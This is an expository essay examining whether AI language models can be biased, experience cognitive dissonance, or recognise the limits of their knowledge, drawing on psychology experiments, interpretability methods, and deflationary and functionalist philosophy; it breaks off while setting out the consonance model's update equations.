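# Whether an AI can be biased, experience cognitive dissonance, and recognise the limits of its own knowledge

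## What the three capacities are, and how a language model works

Psychologists and philosophers have long studied bias, cognitive dissonance and awareness of the limits of one's own knowledge in humans. People now apply the same terms to artificial intelligence, especially to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They describe a model as biased against a group, uneasy about its own contradictions, or unaware of how little it knows. Whether these descriptions can be literally true depends on how the models work and on what the words mean. Some people think that the words, when applied to a machine, only loosely describe its training data or instructions. Others think that the descriptions would be literally true if the machine had an internal state with the right causes and effects. Still others think that the machine must represent its own states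 or feel something.

### Three human cases

Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, imagines a woman named Mary who applies to study mathematics at graduate school. One evaluator rejects her because he believes, and has written books arguing, that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking. Another says she believes in equality but rejects Mary because she seems less suitable, for reasons the evaluator never states and could not defend if questioned. A computer program that learned from the records of successful past students, most of them men, also rejects her. In each case, Mary's sex pushes the decision towards "unsuitable" further than the evidence about her supports. Bias here means a systematic tendency to favour some conclusions more than the evidence supports, so an evaluator who misreads a single transcript has made a mistake but has not shown bias. Philosophers disagree about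 whether a bias must also be a fault.

Cognitive dissonance arises when a person's attitudes, beliefs or actions conflict. For example, someone might find a friend's play tedious but tell her it was wonderful. According to the theory that the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957, this conflict is uncomfortable, and the discomfort pushes the person to restore consistency. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2020) lists the ways Festinger thought people could do this. The person can change one of the conflicting thoughts, and decide that the play was rather good. They can also add a thought that explains the praise, such as that the friend needed encouragement, or tell themselves that a white lie about a play hardly matters.

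People show knowledge of their own limits when they hear an unusual name and can say at once that they have never heard it before. They have no memory of never having heard the name, so the answer has to come from somewhere else. In *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, Mazor (2025) explains this with the example of a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper smells nothing and suspects that the shop has none, then sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working. This makes them more certain that there are no durians, even though they have learned only about their own sense of smell and nothing new about the shop's stock.

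The linguist Benoît de Cornulier, whom Mazor cites, set out the structure of such inferences. Applied to the name, it has two conditions:

1. If the person had heard the name, they would know that they had.
2. The person knows that condition 1 holds.

Someone who meets both conditions and finds no memory of the name can conclude that they never heard it. Condition 2 is knowledge about oneself, which Mazor argues comes from a self-model, a simplified representation of one's own perception, attention and memory. People can use this model to predict what they would notice or recall. Using the results of this self-monitoring to guide behaviour is a form of metacognition, which PsyPost (2014) defines as the ability to think about and evaluate one's own mental processes.

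People also distinguish forgetting a fact from never having known it. In *Ecological validity of don't remember and don't know*, a study of what older and younger adults knew about news events, participants rated the items they did not remember as more familiar than the items they did not know. To measure how well someone knows their limits, researchers often look at calibration, the match between how confident a person is and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who is 70 per cent sure of each of a hundred answers gets about seventy of them right. Researchers may also look at abstention, which is declining to answer a question because one does not know the answer.

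### One dollar against twenty

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports the best-known experiment on dissonance. Seventy-one male students at Stanford University spent an hour on tasks chosen to be dull. For half an hour, each student repeatedly filled a tray with twelve spools and emptied it, using one hand. For another half hour, he repeatedly gave 48 square pegs a quarter turn each.

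The experimenter then falsely told the student that an assistant, who told some participants beforehand that the tasks were fun, had just cancelled. He asked the student to take over, tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable, and be on call in future. One group got a dollar for this and another got twenty. The "next participant" was an undergraduate whom the researchers had hired. When she said a friend had found the experiment boring, most students insisted that it was very interesting. A control group told no lie. Afterwards an interviewer asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The interviewer did not know which group each student belonged to and appeared to be surveying experiments for the psychology department.

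Festinger and Carlsmith predicted that the students who were paid less would come away happier, the reverse of what common sense might suggest. They treated the amount of dissonance as a function of D/(D + C), where D is the combined weight of the thoughts that clash with what the student said and C is the combined weight of the thoughts that support having said it. Suppose D is 2. If being paid one dollar makes C equal to 1, the ratio is 2/3; if being paid twenty dollars makes C equal to 6, the ratio is 1/4. A student paid twenty dollars has a good reason for lying, and so has little dissonance to reduce. A student paid one dollar has more, and can reduce it by deciding that the tasks were not so bad.

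The control group gave an average rating of −0.45, the twenty-dollar group −0.05 and the one-dollar group +1.35. The one-dollar group differed from both of the others by more than chance would readily explain. Festinger and Carlsmith also checked whether the one-dollar students had persuaded themselves by arguing harder. Raters who did not know the payments scored secret recordings of the conversations, and they rated the twenty-dollar students slightly higher on every measure, including persuasiveness. The interviewers did not ask about discomfort, so Festinger and Carlsmith measured a change of opinion and inferred the unpleasant state that was supposed to have caused it.

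The evidence is weak by later standards. In *The legacy of social psychology*, a post on a researcher's blog, Heino (2016) calculated that with twenty students in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was huge, at 0.9 standard deviations. Heino also found that a quarter of the averages in the main table are arithmetically impossible. The average of twenty whole-number ratings must be a multiple of 0.05. The three enjoyment scores are, but the control group's −0.62 for willingness to take part in a similar experiment is not. The researchers also excluded eleven students, seven of them from the one-dollar group, some because they had refused the job or told the woman the truth. Students who are reluctant to lie may be the least likely to change their minds afterwards.

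The design nevertheless became a standard method called induced compliance, in which researchers lead people to act or argue against their own view and then measure their attitude. In later versions, people mostly write a short essay, and researchers vary how free they feel to refuse instead of how much they earn. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this version in 39 laboratories and recruited 4,898 people. Two groups of students wrote in favour of a policy that most of them opposed, such as higher tuition fees. One group was reminded that they were free to decline, and the other was simply told to write. A third group wrote a neutral essay. Dissonance theory predicts more change in the group that felt free, because its members can't blame the instruction for what they wrote. Support for the policy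 rose by 1.00 points in that group and by 0.97 in the instructed group, a difference well within chance. It rose by 0.47 in the group that wrote a neutral essay.

Critics replied that even the students under instruction had felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) granted in *When Replication Fails* that this was possible, but pointed to nine earlier studies that researchers had counted as support for the theory even though their low-choice groups had felt freer still. Most of the earlier experiments they list had fewer than 25 people in each condition. They do not claim to have refuted the theory, and one of the replication's side measures fits it fairly well. On a five-point scale, students who argued against their own view rated themselves more "conflicted" (2.61 and 2.66) than those who wrote a neutral essay (1.89).

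So the secure finding is that people move towards a position after arguing for it. Dissonance could cause this shift, but people might also be persuaded by the arguments they think up while writing, an explanation that psychologists had proposed before 1959. If a machine's opinions shifted after it wrote an essay, that would match the human finding, but researchers would still have to distinguish between at least these two explanations.

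### Having a state, detecting it, reporting it and feeling it

A person can have a state without detecting it. The human visual system assumes that light comes from above, which is why a shaded disc on a flat page looks like a bump or a hollow. As Johnson notes, people learned of this assumption from vision science, because looking inward does not reveal it. In much the same way, the evaluator who says she believes in equality does not detect her own bias by looking inward.

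Information can also guide behaviour without reaching a person's reports. PsyPost gives the example of blindsight, in which people tell visual stimuli apart while insisting that they cannot see them and are only guessing. Mazor thinks parts of the self-model also guide what people do without being open to introspection. A person may also say "I suppose I'm biased" without having noticed any bias, out of politeness or because a training course taught them to say it. Introspection in the strict sense is a report of a state that is caused by the state itself and that an outside observer could not make equally well.

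Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues describe dissonance as a sequence in which a person judges that two thoughts conflict, feels a negative emotion as a result, and then acts to relieve it. At least in principle, the judgement can occur without the emotion. For example, a database that rejects an entry because it contradicts an earlier one has detected a conflict, but nobody supposes that it feels anything.

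The three capacities require different things from this list. Bias, as defined above, requires only that the tendency exist. Dissonance, as Festinger described it, requires that something register the conflict and that the conflict be unpleasant, though whether the unpleasantness is essential is disputed. Knowing that one lacks an answer requires some sign of the lack to affect behaviour, so that the person stops, asks or looks it up. That sign may not need to be put into words, and it does not obviously need to be felt.

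### How a language model works

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability goes to "Paris". To produce a reply, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

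A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. The weights, of which a large model has many billions, are set during training and in ordinary use stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are temporary numbers that the model computes from a particular text. The model is a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, which the next layer transforms. If a model has a standing tendency to mark women down, that tendency lies in the weights, whereas if it is currently treating a particular sentence as false, that has to show up in the activations.

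The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time. It usually holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Unlike a person, who remembers having just lied for a dollar, a model with no other memory has access to its past replies only through this window. The same sequence of tokens produces the same activations whoever wrote it, so if a researcher inserts an essay and labels it as the model's own work, the model processes it exactly as it would an identical essay that it had written. Researchers therefore need to watch for context effects, which are changes in output caused by text already in the window.

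Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a program runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. More exactly, it reduces the average of −log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), which is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability. A model can lower this average by learning grammar and facts, and also the prejudices in the text and the ways people talk about their own minds. It can therefore produce the sentence "I'm not sure" because people write it in similar contexts, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to being unsure.

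Developers then post-train the model on examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer or that a computer can check. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article about an international scientific review, describes post-training as refining a model for specific tasks, and reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant with a recognisable manner, and can make it readier to hedge, apologise or decline a question. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes such models as generating and comparing several outcomes before settling on one. The written reasoning enters the context window and so can affect the answer, but it is not necessarily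 a full or accurate record of the computation that produced it.

### Reading and changing activations

A model's written output can mislead, so researchers also examine its activations directly. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one piece of information in them. To build a probe for truth, a researcher feeds the model many true and false statements, records the list of activations h at some layer for each, and looks for a list of weights w and a number b such that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. (The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.) If the probe also works on statements that weren't used to build it, the activations contain information that separates true from false. However, the model may not use that information, and the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with truth in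 the examples, such as how common a phrase is.

A feature is a direction in the space of activations that tends to be active when a particular concept is relevant. A list of a thousand activations can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and how far the point lies along a direction measures how active that feature is. Researchers find some features by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from the average for another. They find others with a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few directions in a very large set. A researcher then reads the passages that activate a direction most and names it, for instance "contradiction" or "unfamiliar person". The name is an interpretation and can be wrong. For example, a direction that is active on stories about embarrassed people may reflect the topic of embarrassment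 rather than any state of the model's own.

Steering tests whether a direction influences a model's output, which a probe alone cannot establish. While the model processes a text, the researcher adds a chosen direction v to the activations, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. If strengthening an "unfamiliar person" direction makes a model decline questions about famous people whom it otherwise describes correctly, then that direction influences whether the model answers. However, a strong enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model, because it produces activations that no ordinary text would. Careful experiments therefore compare the chosen direction with random directions of the same size, and check that the output changes in the predicted way rather than merely getting worse.

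## The view that the words describe only the data and the prompt

According to the deflationary view, people who call a language model biased, uneasy or unaware of its own ignorance are describing its training text, the instructions in its context window, or their own tendency to attribute a mind to whatever writes fluently, rather than a state of the model. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) contrast this view in *Deflating Deflationism* with inflationism, which holds that at least some talk of mental states in language models is accurate. They note that few writers are deflationists about everything. Someone might, for instance, accept that a model has beliefs but deny that it feels anything.

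On this view, "the model is biased against women" is shorthand for a claim about its training text or its prompt. Someone who holds this view can agree that the output favours men more than the evidence supports, and that this does harm, while denying that the model has any opinion of women. Cognitive dissonance is harder to restate as a claim about the text or prompt, because it requires conflicting attitudes. If a model has no attitudes, a chatbot that writes "I feel torn about this" or "I don't know" is only continuing a conversation in which a person might well write that. On this view the chatbot also has no knowledge, so it isn't misjudging the limits of its knowledge when it invents a book title.

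The arguments for the view are largely independent of one another, and they do not all count against the same capacities.

### Text without a speaker

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender et al., 2021) argues that language models produce text without any intention to communicate or any model of the world or the reader. When people talk, they share common ground, intend to get something across, and keep track of what the listener has in mind. A language model's training data contains only strings of words, not the act of sharing a thought with someone. On this account, readers supply the coherence themselves, because they can't help treating words as someone's attempt to say something. The paper calls such a system a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches word sequences together according to probabilities "without any reference to meaning".

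Their account of bias fits this picture. Someone who describes a woman's complaint of sexism as a "tantrum" puts a stereotype into the written record, and a model trained on many such texts will reproduce the association. They add that models can amplify the biases in their input. The output is then more biased than the text, which complicates the claim that the bias is only in the data.

In public debate, people often reduce this argument to the remark that a model is "just a next-token predictor". In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) call such dismissals "Justaism", a label from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and complain that people who make them rarely specify what the model is supposed to lack. They say that by the same reasoning humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors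 for leaving descendants, yet a simple objective can produce a complicated system. They grant that the ancestral environment may have been richer than a body of text, and so more favourable to thought. But people wrote that text with aims, and a model that captured those aims would predict it better. Post-training also adds other objectives, such as rule-based rewards, so it is often false that a model has learned only to predict text. This reply shows that a system trained on a simple objective need not be simple, but it doesn't establish that any model has attitudes, and Hussain and colleagues don't claim that it does.

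Grzankowski and colleagues question whether the two explanations compete. To predict what follows "2 + 2 =", a system has to do the sum or remember the result, so calling the task prediction does not rule out that the system does arithmetic. Similarly, explaining people's behaviour by their nerve cells does not obviously rule out explaining it by their beliefs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the mistake of treating such explanations as competing to denying that a piano can produce harmony because it consists of hammers striking strings. Saying that a model "predicts the next token" also does not help anyone tell which problems it will get right, because the description fits any output.

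However, Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for descriptions of experience. Models learn from a great many human descriptions of this kind, which plausibly explains in full why they can produce them. A chatbot's statement that it finds a contradiction uncomfortable is therefore weak evidence of discomfort, even for someone who rejects the rest of the argument.

Bender and Gebru's argument is stronger than the slogan because they specify what is missing. Hussain and colleagues exempt the distinction between form and meaning from their criticism and regard it as a serious theoretical objection. Part of it can be tested by experiment. If training on text leaves a model with internal states that represent how things are, then there is a model of the world behind its output. The tests for belief described in a later section bear directly on this. The missing intention to communicate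 matters less for bias, since the admissions program that rejected Mary made decisions biased against her without intending to communicate anything.

The argument also applies only to models that have learned from linguistic form alone, so it covers fewer systems than people often suppose. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, does not count "AI systems" as stochastic parrots. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes one relevant difference, which is that when software lets a model use tools, the predicted tokens can select actions, and the results return to the context window and shape the next prediction.

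### A character in a script

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, attribute a chatbot's apparent attitudes to a fictional character. The chatbot's context window usually opens with a passage, hidden from the user, that introduces a helpful assistant as a script introduces a part. The model continues the script with lines that such an assistant would plausibly speak. On this account, a prejudice or an expression of doubt or unease belongs to the character, as Iago's malice belongs to Iago and not to the actor.

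Shanahan and colleagues support this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, puts yes-or-no questions to it, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because it had never settled on one. They think the model also keeps many possible characters open, and that the conversation gradually narrows them down. They conclude that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down".

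Suppose a model finished training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it now names France, the 2018 winners, as champions. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the model literally believes this. In their view, it is playing a truthful, well-informed person of 2018. They still offer a way to distinguish such an error from pure invention by generating the answer many times. Invented answers vary widely in meaning, whereas an answer based on wrong information in the weights stays much the same. A deceptive character's answers might also be stable, but they should change with the audience. For example, a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age.

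This test poses some difficulty for the deflationist. If an answer stays the same because of information stored in the weights, any truthful character the model plays will draw on that information, so an error in it is not specific to one character. Similarly, if a model rates women lower whether it plays a cheerful assistant or a stern professor, the pattern must come from something the characters share. If the bias disappears when the prompt changes, the role-play account fits well.

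The paper is about base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. Shanahan and colleagues say that the effect of further training on their account is "unclear" and that the line between the model and its characters may start to break down, though they still recommend the metaphor for such models. Most people now talk to models that developers have trained extensively to keep a consistent manner. The twenty-questions example also fits newer models less well. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a chatbot could write its chosen object in notes hidden from the user, and models that write out their reasoning before answering can do this. The idea of role-play does not apply to a system that produces no dialogue, such as a program that sorts applications.

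### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter, such as a student talking at length about a book they haven't read, does not care what is true. Some philosophers argue that chatbots are bullshitters in this sense because they are indifferent to truth whether or not they have intentions. A chatbot without intentions does not intend to tell the truth. If a chatbot does have intentions, they reflect what its developers designed it to do, which is to produce text like a person's, and such text is often true but need not be.

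These philosophers also reject the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements, because it suggests that a process which normally perceives the world has gone wrong, when the same process produces both true and false answers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) similarly claims that nothing inside a language model distinguishes fact from fiction, so a model always "hallucinates" and is merely right much of the time. If so, a model cannot know that it lacks an answer, since nothing in it differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't.

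The argument is weakest where it infers from indifference that no such difference exists. A car's fuel gauge does not care about fuel, but it registers when the tank is low and can switch on a warning light. Knowing one's limits, in the sense set out earlier, requires a sign of missing knowledge that affects behaviour, and a system could have such a sign without valuing truth. Researchers can use probes and steering to test whether language models have one. Indifference is even weaker evidence against bias, since a bluffer can be prejudiced. It is stronger evidence against dissonance, at least on Festinger's account, which requires that inconsistency bother the person.

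The premise that chatbots are designed to produce human-sounding text has also become less secure. The rule-based rewards that Hussain and colleagues mention depend on whether an answer is right, not on how natural it sounds, so developers are training for correctness on tasks where a computer can check the result. The argument is therefore strongest against models that have had little such training, and on questions that nobody can check automatically. It never applied to a program trained to forecast rain by scoring its forecasts against the weather.

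### Answers that follow the wording

A person who opposes the death penalty will not start to favour it because a questionnaire replaces a colon with a dash. If a model's answers do change in this way, a stable attitude seems a poor explanation for any of them. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a tutor whose pupil does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would begin to suspect that the pupil had memorised the questions.

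In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much a prompt's layout alone affects accuracy. For each of 53 tasks, they tried ten layouts that differed in capital letters, spacing, punctuation and numbering but kept the same meaning. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect.

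Much of this sensitivity to the prompt may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions checks which listed option the model makes most probable. The other method uses a second language model to judge whether the reply means the same as the correct answer. For the model Gemma-2 on a set of science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 0.28 under conventional scoring and 0.005 under the judge. The model was the same, so the scoring must account for the difference. Some sensitivity remained. When people marked a sample of answers, 73 per cent of the questions were either right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve. However, both studies measured accuracy on tasks, and a model could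 answer factual questions consistently while the opinions it expressed varied with the prompt.

Schröder and colleagues studied moral judgements and found nearly the reverse problem. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder and colleagues chose 30 of these scenarios and altered a few words, sometimes a single letter, to change the meaning greatly. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". They asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models, ten times each. One of the models, Centaur, had further training on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

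On the original wording, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the altered wording, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's average rating for the beard went from −2.94 to +0.48, while that of GPT-4o-mini stayed close to the bottom of the scale, at −3.90 and then −3.82. Across all the scenarios the ratings moved by these amounts on average:

| Raters | Average change in rating |
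|---|---|
| People | 2.20 |
| Centaur | 1.25 |
| Llama-3.1 70b | 1.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 |

When the meaning changed, the models' ratings moved much less than people's. This is also evidence against the models having attitudes, because someone who disapproves of humiliating old men has no reason to disapprove of shaving them. Schröder and colleagues infer that models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning.

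Grzankowski and colleagues would urge caution here, because people make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. The familiar phrase triggers the answer before they use what they know. Linguists call this a gap between competence (what someone is able to do) and performance (what they do on a given occasion). A model that misses "shave" might likewise have a view about shaming and fail to apply it properly. This explanation works well for isolated slips, but less well for GPT-4o-mini, which missed most of the changes that people noticed, even though the instructions had warned that surprising words were not errors. Llama and Centaur did better, and all four models are old, so the result cannot show what current ones do.

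Human attitudes also shift. In the replication in 39 laboratories, students moved about a point towards a policy after writing one essay in favour of it. A standard of stability that excludes every model that shifts under such pressure would also exclude those students.

### Whether the words apply only to humans

An argument that covered every AI would have to rest on something they all share, and it is not clear what that would be. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. The most obvious shared feature is that they are machines. Hussain and colleagues accept that if cognition is human by definition, ascribing it to a machine is a category error, but they find this argument unproductive. Biologists once reserved emotion and self-awareness for humans, and learned a good deal about other animals when they stopped.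 A more moderate version of the claim is that ascribing cognition to a machine requires very strong evidence, because people have credited even simple chat programs with thought. Hussain and colleagues answer that people also tend to treat their own minds as too special to compare with anything else.

A related difficulty is how closely a state must resemble the human one to deserve the same name. Grzankowski and colleagues give an example that bears on dissonance. People usually feel bad when they meet evidence against something they believe. If that discomfort is part of belief, a system that cannot feel it has no beliefs, and so none that could conflict. But even a chess computer has beliefs if a belief is whatever lets a system make simple assertions or choose between actions according to context. Experiments on wording cannot show which definition is right, and how much a given failure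 counts against a model depends on the answer.

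## The view that playing the right role is enough

Functionalists hold that a belief or a desire is whatever has certain causes, affects other states in certain ways and leads to certain behaviour. On this view, the material does not matter, just as a clock can run on either a spring or a quartz crystal. *Against Coercion* (2026) explains that functionalists think the same mental state could occur in a human brain, a Martian brain or an AI, provided it played the same causal role in each.

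The same test applies to bias, cognitive dissonance and knowledge of one's limits. A system has cognitive dissonance, for example, if a conflict among its attitudes and actions produces a state that makes it change one of them. That state must involve a feeling only if the feeling helps cause the change. Johnson's account of bias is functional in the same sense.

### Beliefs in thermostats and chess programs

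In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) wrote that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Suppose a shared computer refuses to run someone's program. The system may "believe" that the user has used up their quota, or that the program has just run. An engineer can test these guesses while knowing little about how the system works internally. Even an engineer who has the complete code usually can't observe the system's current state, and simulating it might be far too slow.

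McCarthy wrote B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. He thought it impossible to define B once for every machine, so he gave criteria for judging any proposed B. The beliefs it assigns should include obvious consequences of one another and change sensibly as observations come in. Together with the machine's goals, they should explain its behaviour. There should be no more of them than are needed to explain its behaviour, so a stone is assigned none. They should also be as consistent as possible, although McCarthy admitted that people and machines will sometimes have inconsistent beliefs.

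The preference for consistency makes dissonance harder to ascribe than belief. If a machine's behaviour seems to express two conflicting beliefs, an interpreter who follows these criteria has reason to look for a reading in which the machine holds only one of them or changed its mind in between.

McCarthy's criteria also allow for knowledge of one's limits. He counted a program's checking whether it has some information, and asking for it if not, as a simple form of introspection. His home heating system lacked even this ability. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether one of the thermostats had a false belief about the temperature. In fact, a controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but the valve was stuck, and the system did not register the failure. A better system, McCarthy wrote, would know whether its actions had succeeded.

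The philosopher Daniel Dennett had defended a similar approach, which he called taking the intentional stance, in a 1971 article, "Intentional Systems". It involves treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. People do this when they expect a chess computer to protect its queen, even though they have never seen its code. McCarthy agreed with Dennett's reasons but thought Dennett had credited chess programs with too much. Their beliefs were almost always about particular positions rather than chess in general, and McCarthy thought this explained many of their weaknesses.

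### Behaviour alone or the right causes as well

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that functionalism can't settle whether a machine has mental states until someone specifies the role those states must play. One version, narrow dispositionalism, defines the role entirely by how a system is disposed to behave and reason, and implies that agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires. Another version, psychofunctionalism, takes the role from the scientific study of human minds. A psychofunctionalist may deny that these agents have beliefs, because their internal workings are so different from those of human minds. Pelczar takes a largely behavioural position in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, arguing that a system can have a mind if its inputs and outputs are related in much the way a brain's are, whatever structure produces them.

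McCarthy thought purely behavioural definitions were awkward because one mental state can stop another from showing. For example, someone may think you are stupid but be too polite to say so. Dissonance poses a further problem, because reducing dissonance and being persuaded by one's own essay are different causes that could lead to the same answer on a questionnaire. A behavioural functionalist could look for other situations in which the two processes lead to different behaviour, but in a machine, researchers can often examine the causes directly.

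*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) takes this approach to language models. Its main example is a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. Probes could read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers edit the activations that seem to represent a square and see whether the model's next moves change to suit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from such experiments that language models have internal representations that help cause their output.

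They are less sure about beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. A model's output would have to be consistent enough to be best explained by the pursuit of a goal. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but inconclusive. This uncertainty matters more for dissonance than for bias, because a biased representation can distort an answer without being part of a plan, whereas dissonance, on the functional account, requires the system to act in response to a conflict.

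Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further and argue that models such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They say a model's mistakes do not show otherwise, since people make similar ones. A functionalist could accept their conclusion, but they describe their approach as evidential rather than functionalist, and they deliberately leave consciousness out. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), their argument is that observers make sense of a chatbot by attributing a whole set of attitudes and abilities to it together. So someone can accept that a chatbot has beliefs because this makes the best sense of the evidence, without first deciding what role defines a belief.

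### Programs that explained away bad news

Researchers were building programs with conflicted beliefs long before language models. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Abelson and his colleague J. Douglas Carroll described an "ideology machine", a program modelled on the American politician Barry Goldwater. Wardrip-Fruin (2008) explains in *EP 4.3* that the program stored beliefs as pairs, such as "Cuba" with "subverts Latin America", and gave each element a number for how good or bad it was. A user would then enter a claim and its source, such as the Democrat Adlai Stevenson saying that Cuba threatens Latin America.

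To test whether a claim was credible, the program first searched its stored beliefs for the claim or its opposite. If it found neither, it looked for related cases. It accepted a claim about liberals, for instance, if at least half of the liberals in its memory had done something similar. Its response then depended on its numerical ratings. If a trusted source reported that a good actor had done something good, the program expressed joy and stored the claim. If it gave the source a low rating, or if a good actor had apparently done something bad, it tried to get rid of the claim.

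One method was denial. The program formed the opposite claim and ran the credibility test on that, under instructions to find it credible if at all possible. The other method was rationalization, which took three forms:

- Someone else controls the actor and is really responsible.
- The action was an accidental result of something else that the actor intended.
- The action will eventually lead to a better outcome.

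Abelson and Carroll illustrated the third form with a self-deprecating joke: "My simulation produced silly results" is upsetting, but silly results enrich one's understanding. The program also recorded which excuses had worked and tried similar ones first next time, so it could develop a style of rationalizing that they called "paranoid" or "apologetic".

By functional standards, this program does quite well. It requires less evidence for claims that suit its existing evaluations, so it is biased in this report's sense. It also detects clashes and removes them, much as people do, on Festinger's account, when they add a thought that explains an awkward fact. But its beliefs concern only the words in its memory, and it could learn about Cuba only from what someone typed.

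The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built programs of this kind to study mental illness. A Stanford research centre's page about him, CASBS's *Kenneth Colby*, lists two 1964 papers, one on programming a model of neurosis and the other on treating neurotic programs experimentally. A later program imitated paranoia. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) defined a belief as accepting, rejecting or being uncertain about the truth of a representation of some situation. They would consider the simulation successful if psychiatrists who interviewed it could not distinguish its behaviour from a patient's.

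The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum mocked this standard in 1974. Wardrip-Fruin recounts that Weizenbaum published a short program that answered every input with a blank, and announced that it simulated autism, which he caricatured as a failure to respond at all. The parody counts against judging a model by a narrow range of behaviour. A behavioural functionalist can reply that people with autism do many things the program doesn't, so a broader test would have distinguished them from it. But psychiatrists in an interview also see only a narrow range of behaviour, and a program could pass by storing suitable replies, without accepting or rejecting anything.

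### The consonance model

The fullest functional account of dissonance is the consonance model, developed by the psychologists Thomas Shultz and Mark Lepper. In *Cognitive dissonance reduction as constraint satisfaction* (1996), they treated a person's attitudes and actions as a small network that settles into a more consistent state.

Each thought in the network is a pair of units, one for its positive side and one for its negative side. Each unit has an activation, and the thought's overall value is the positive unit's activation minus the negative unit's. Someone who opposes higher tuition fees might have 0 on the positive unit and 0.5 on the negative one, which gives an attitude of −0.5. The connections between units have weights from −1 to +1. A positive weight means that two units support each other, and a negative weight means that they oppose each other. The consonance of the whole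 network is the sum, over all pairs of units i and j, of the weight between them times their two activations:

consonance = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ

Consonance is high when units that support each other are both active, and low when units that oppose each other are both active. The program then updates the units over many rounds. It first works out how strongly the other units push unit i:

netᵢ = resistᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ

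If the result is zero or more, the activation moves towards its ceiling. If it is negative, the activation moves towards its floor:

new aᵢ = aᵢ + netᵢ × (ceiling − aᵢ), when netᵢ ≥ 0

new aᵢ = aᵢ + netᵢ × (aᵢ − floor), when netᵢ < 0

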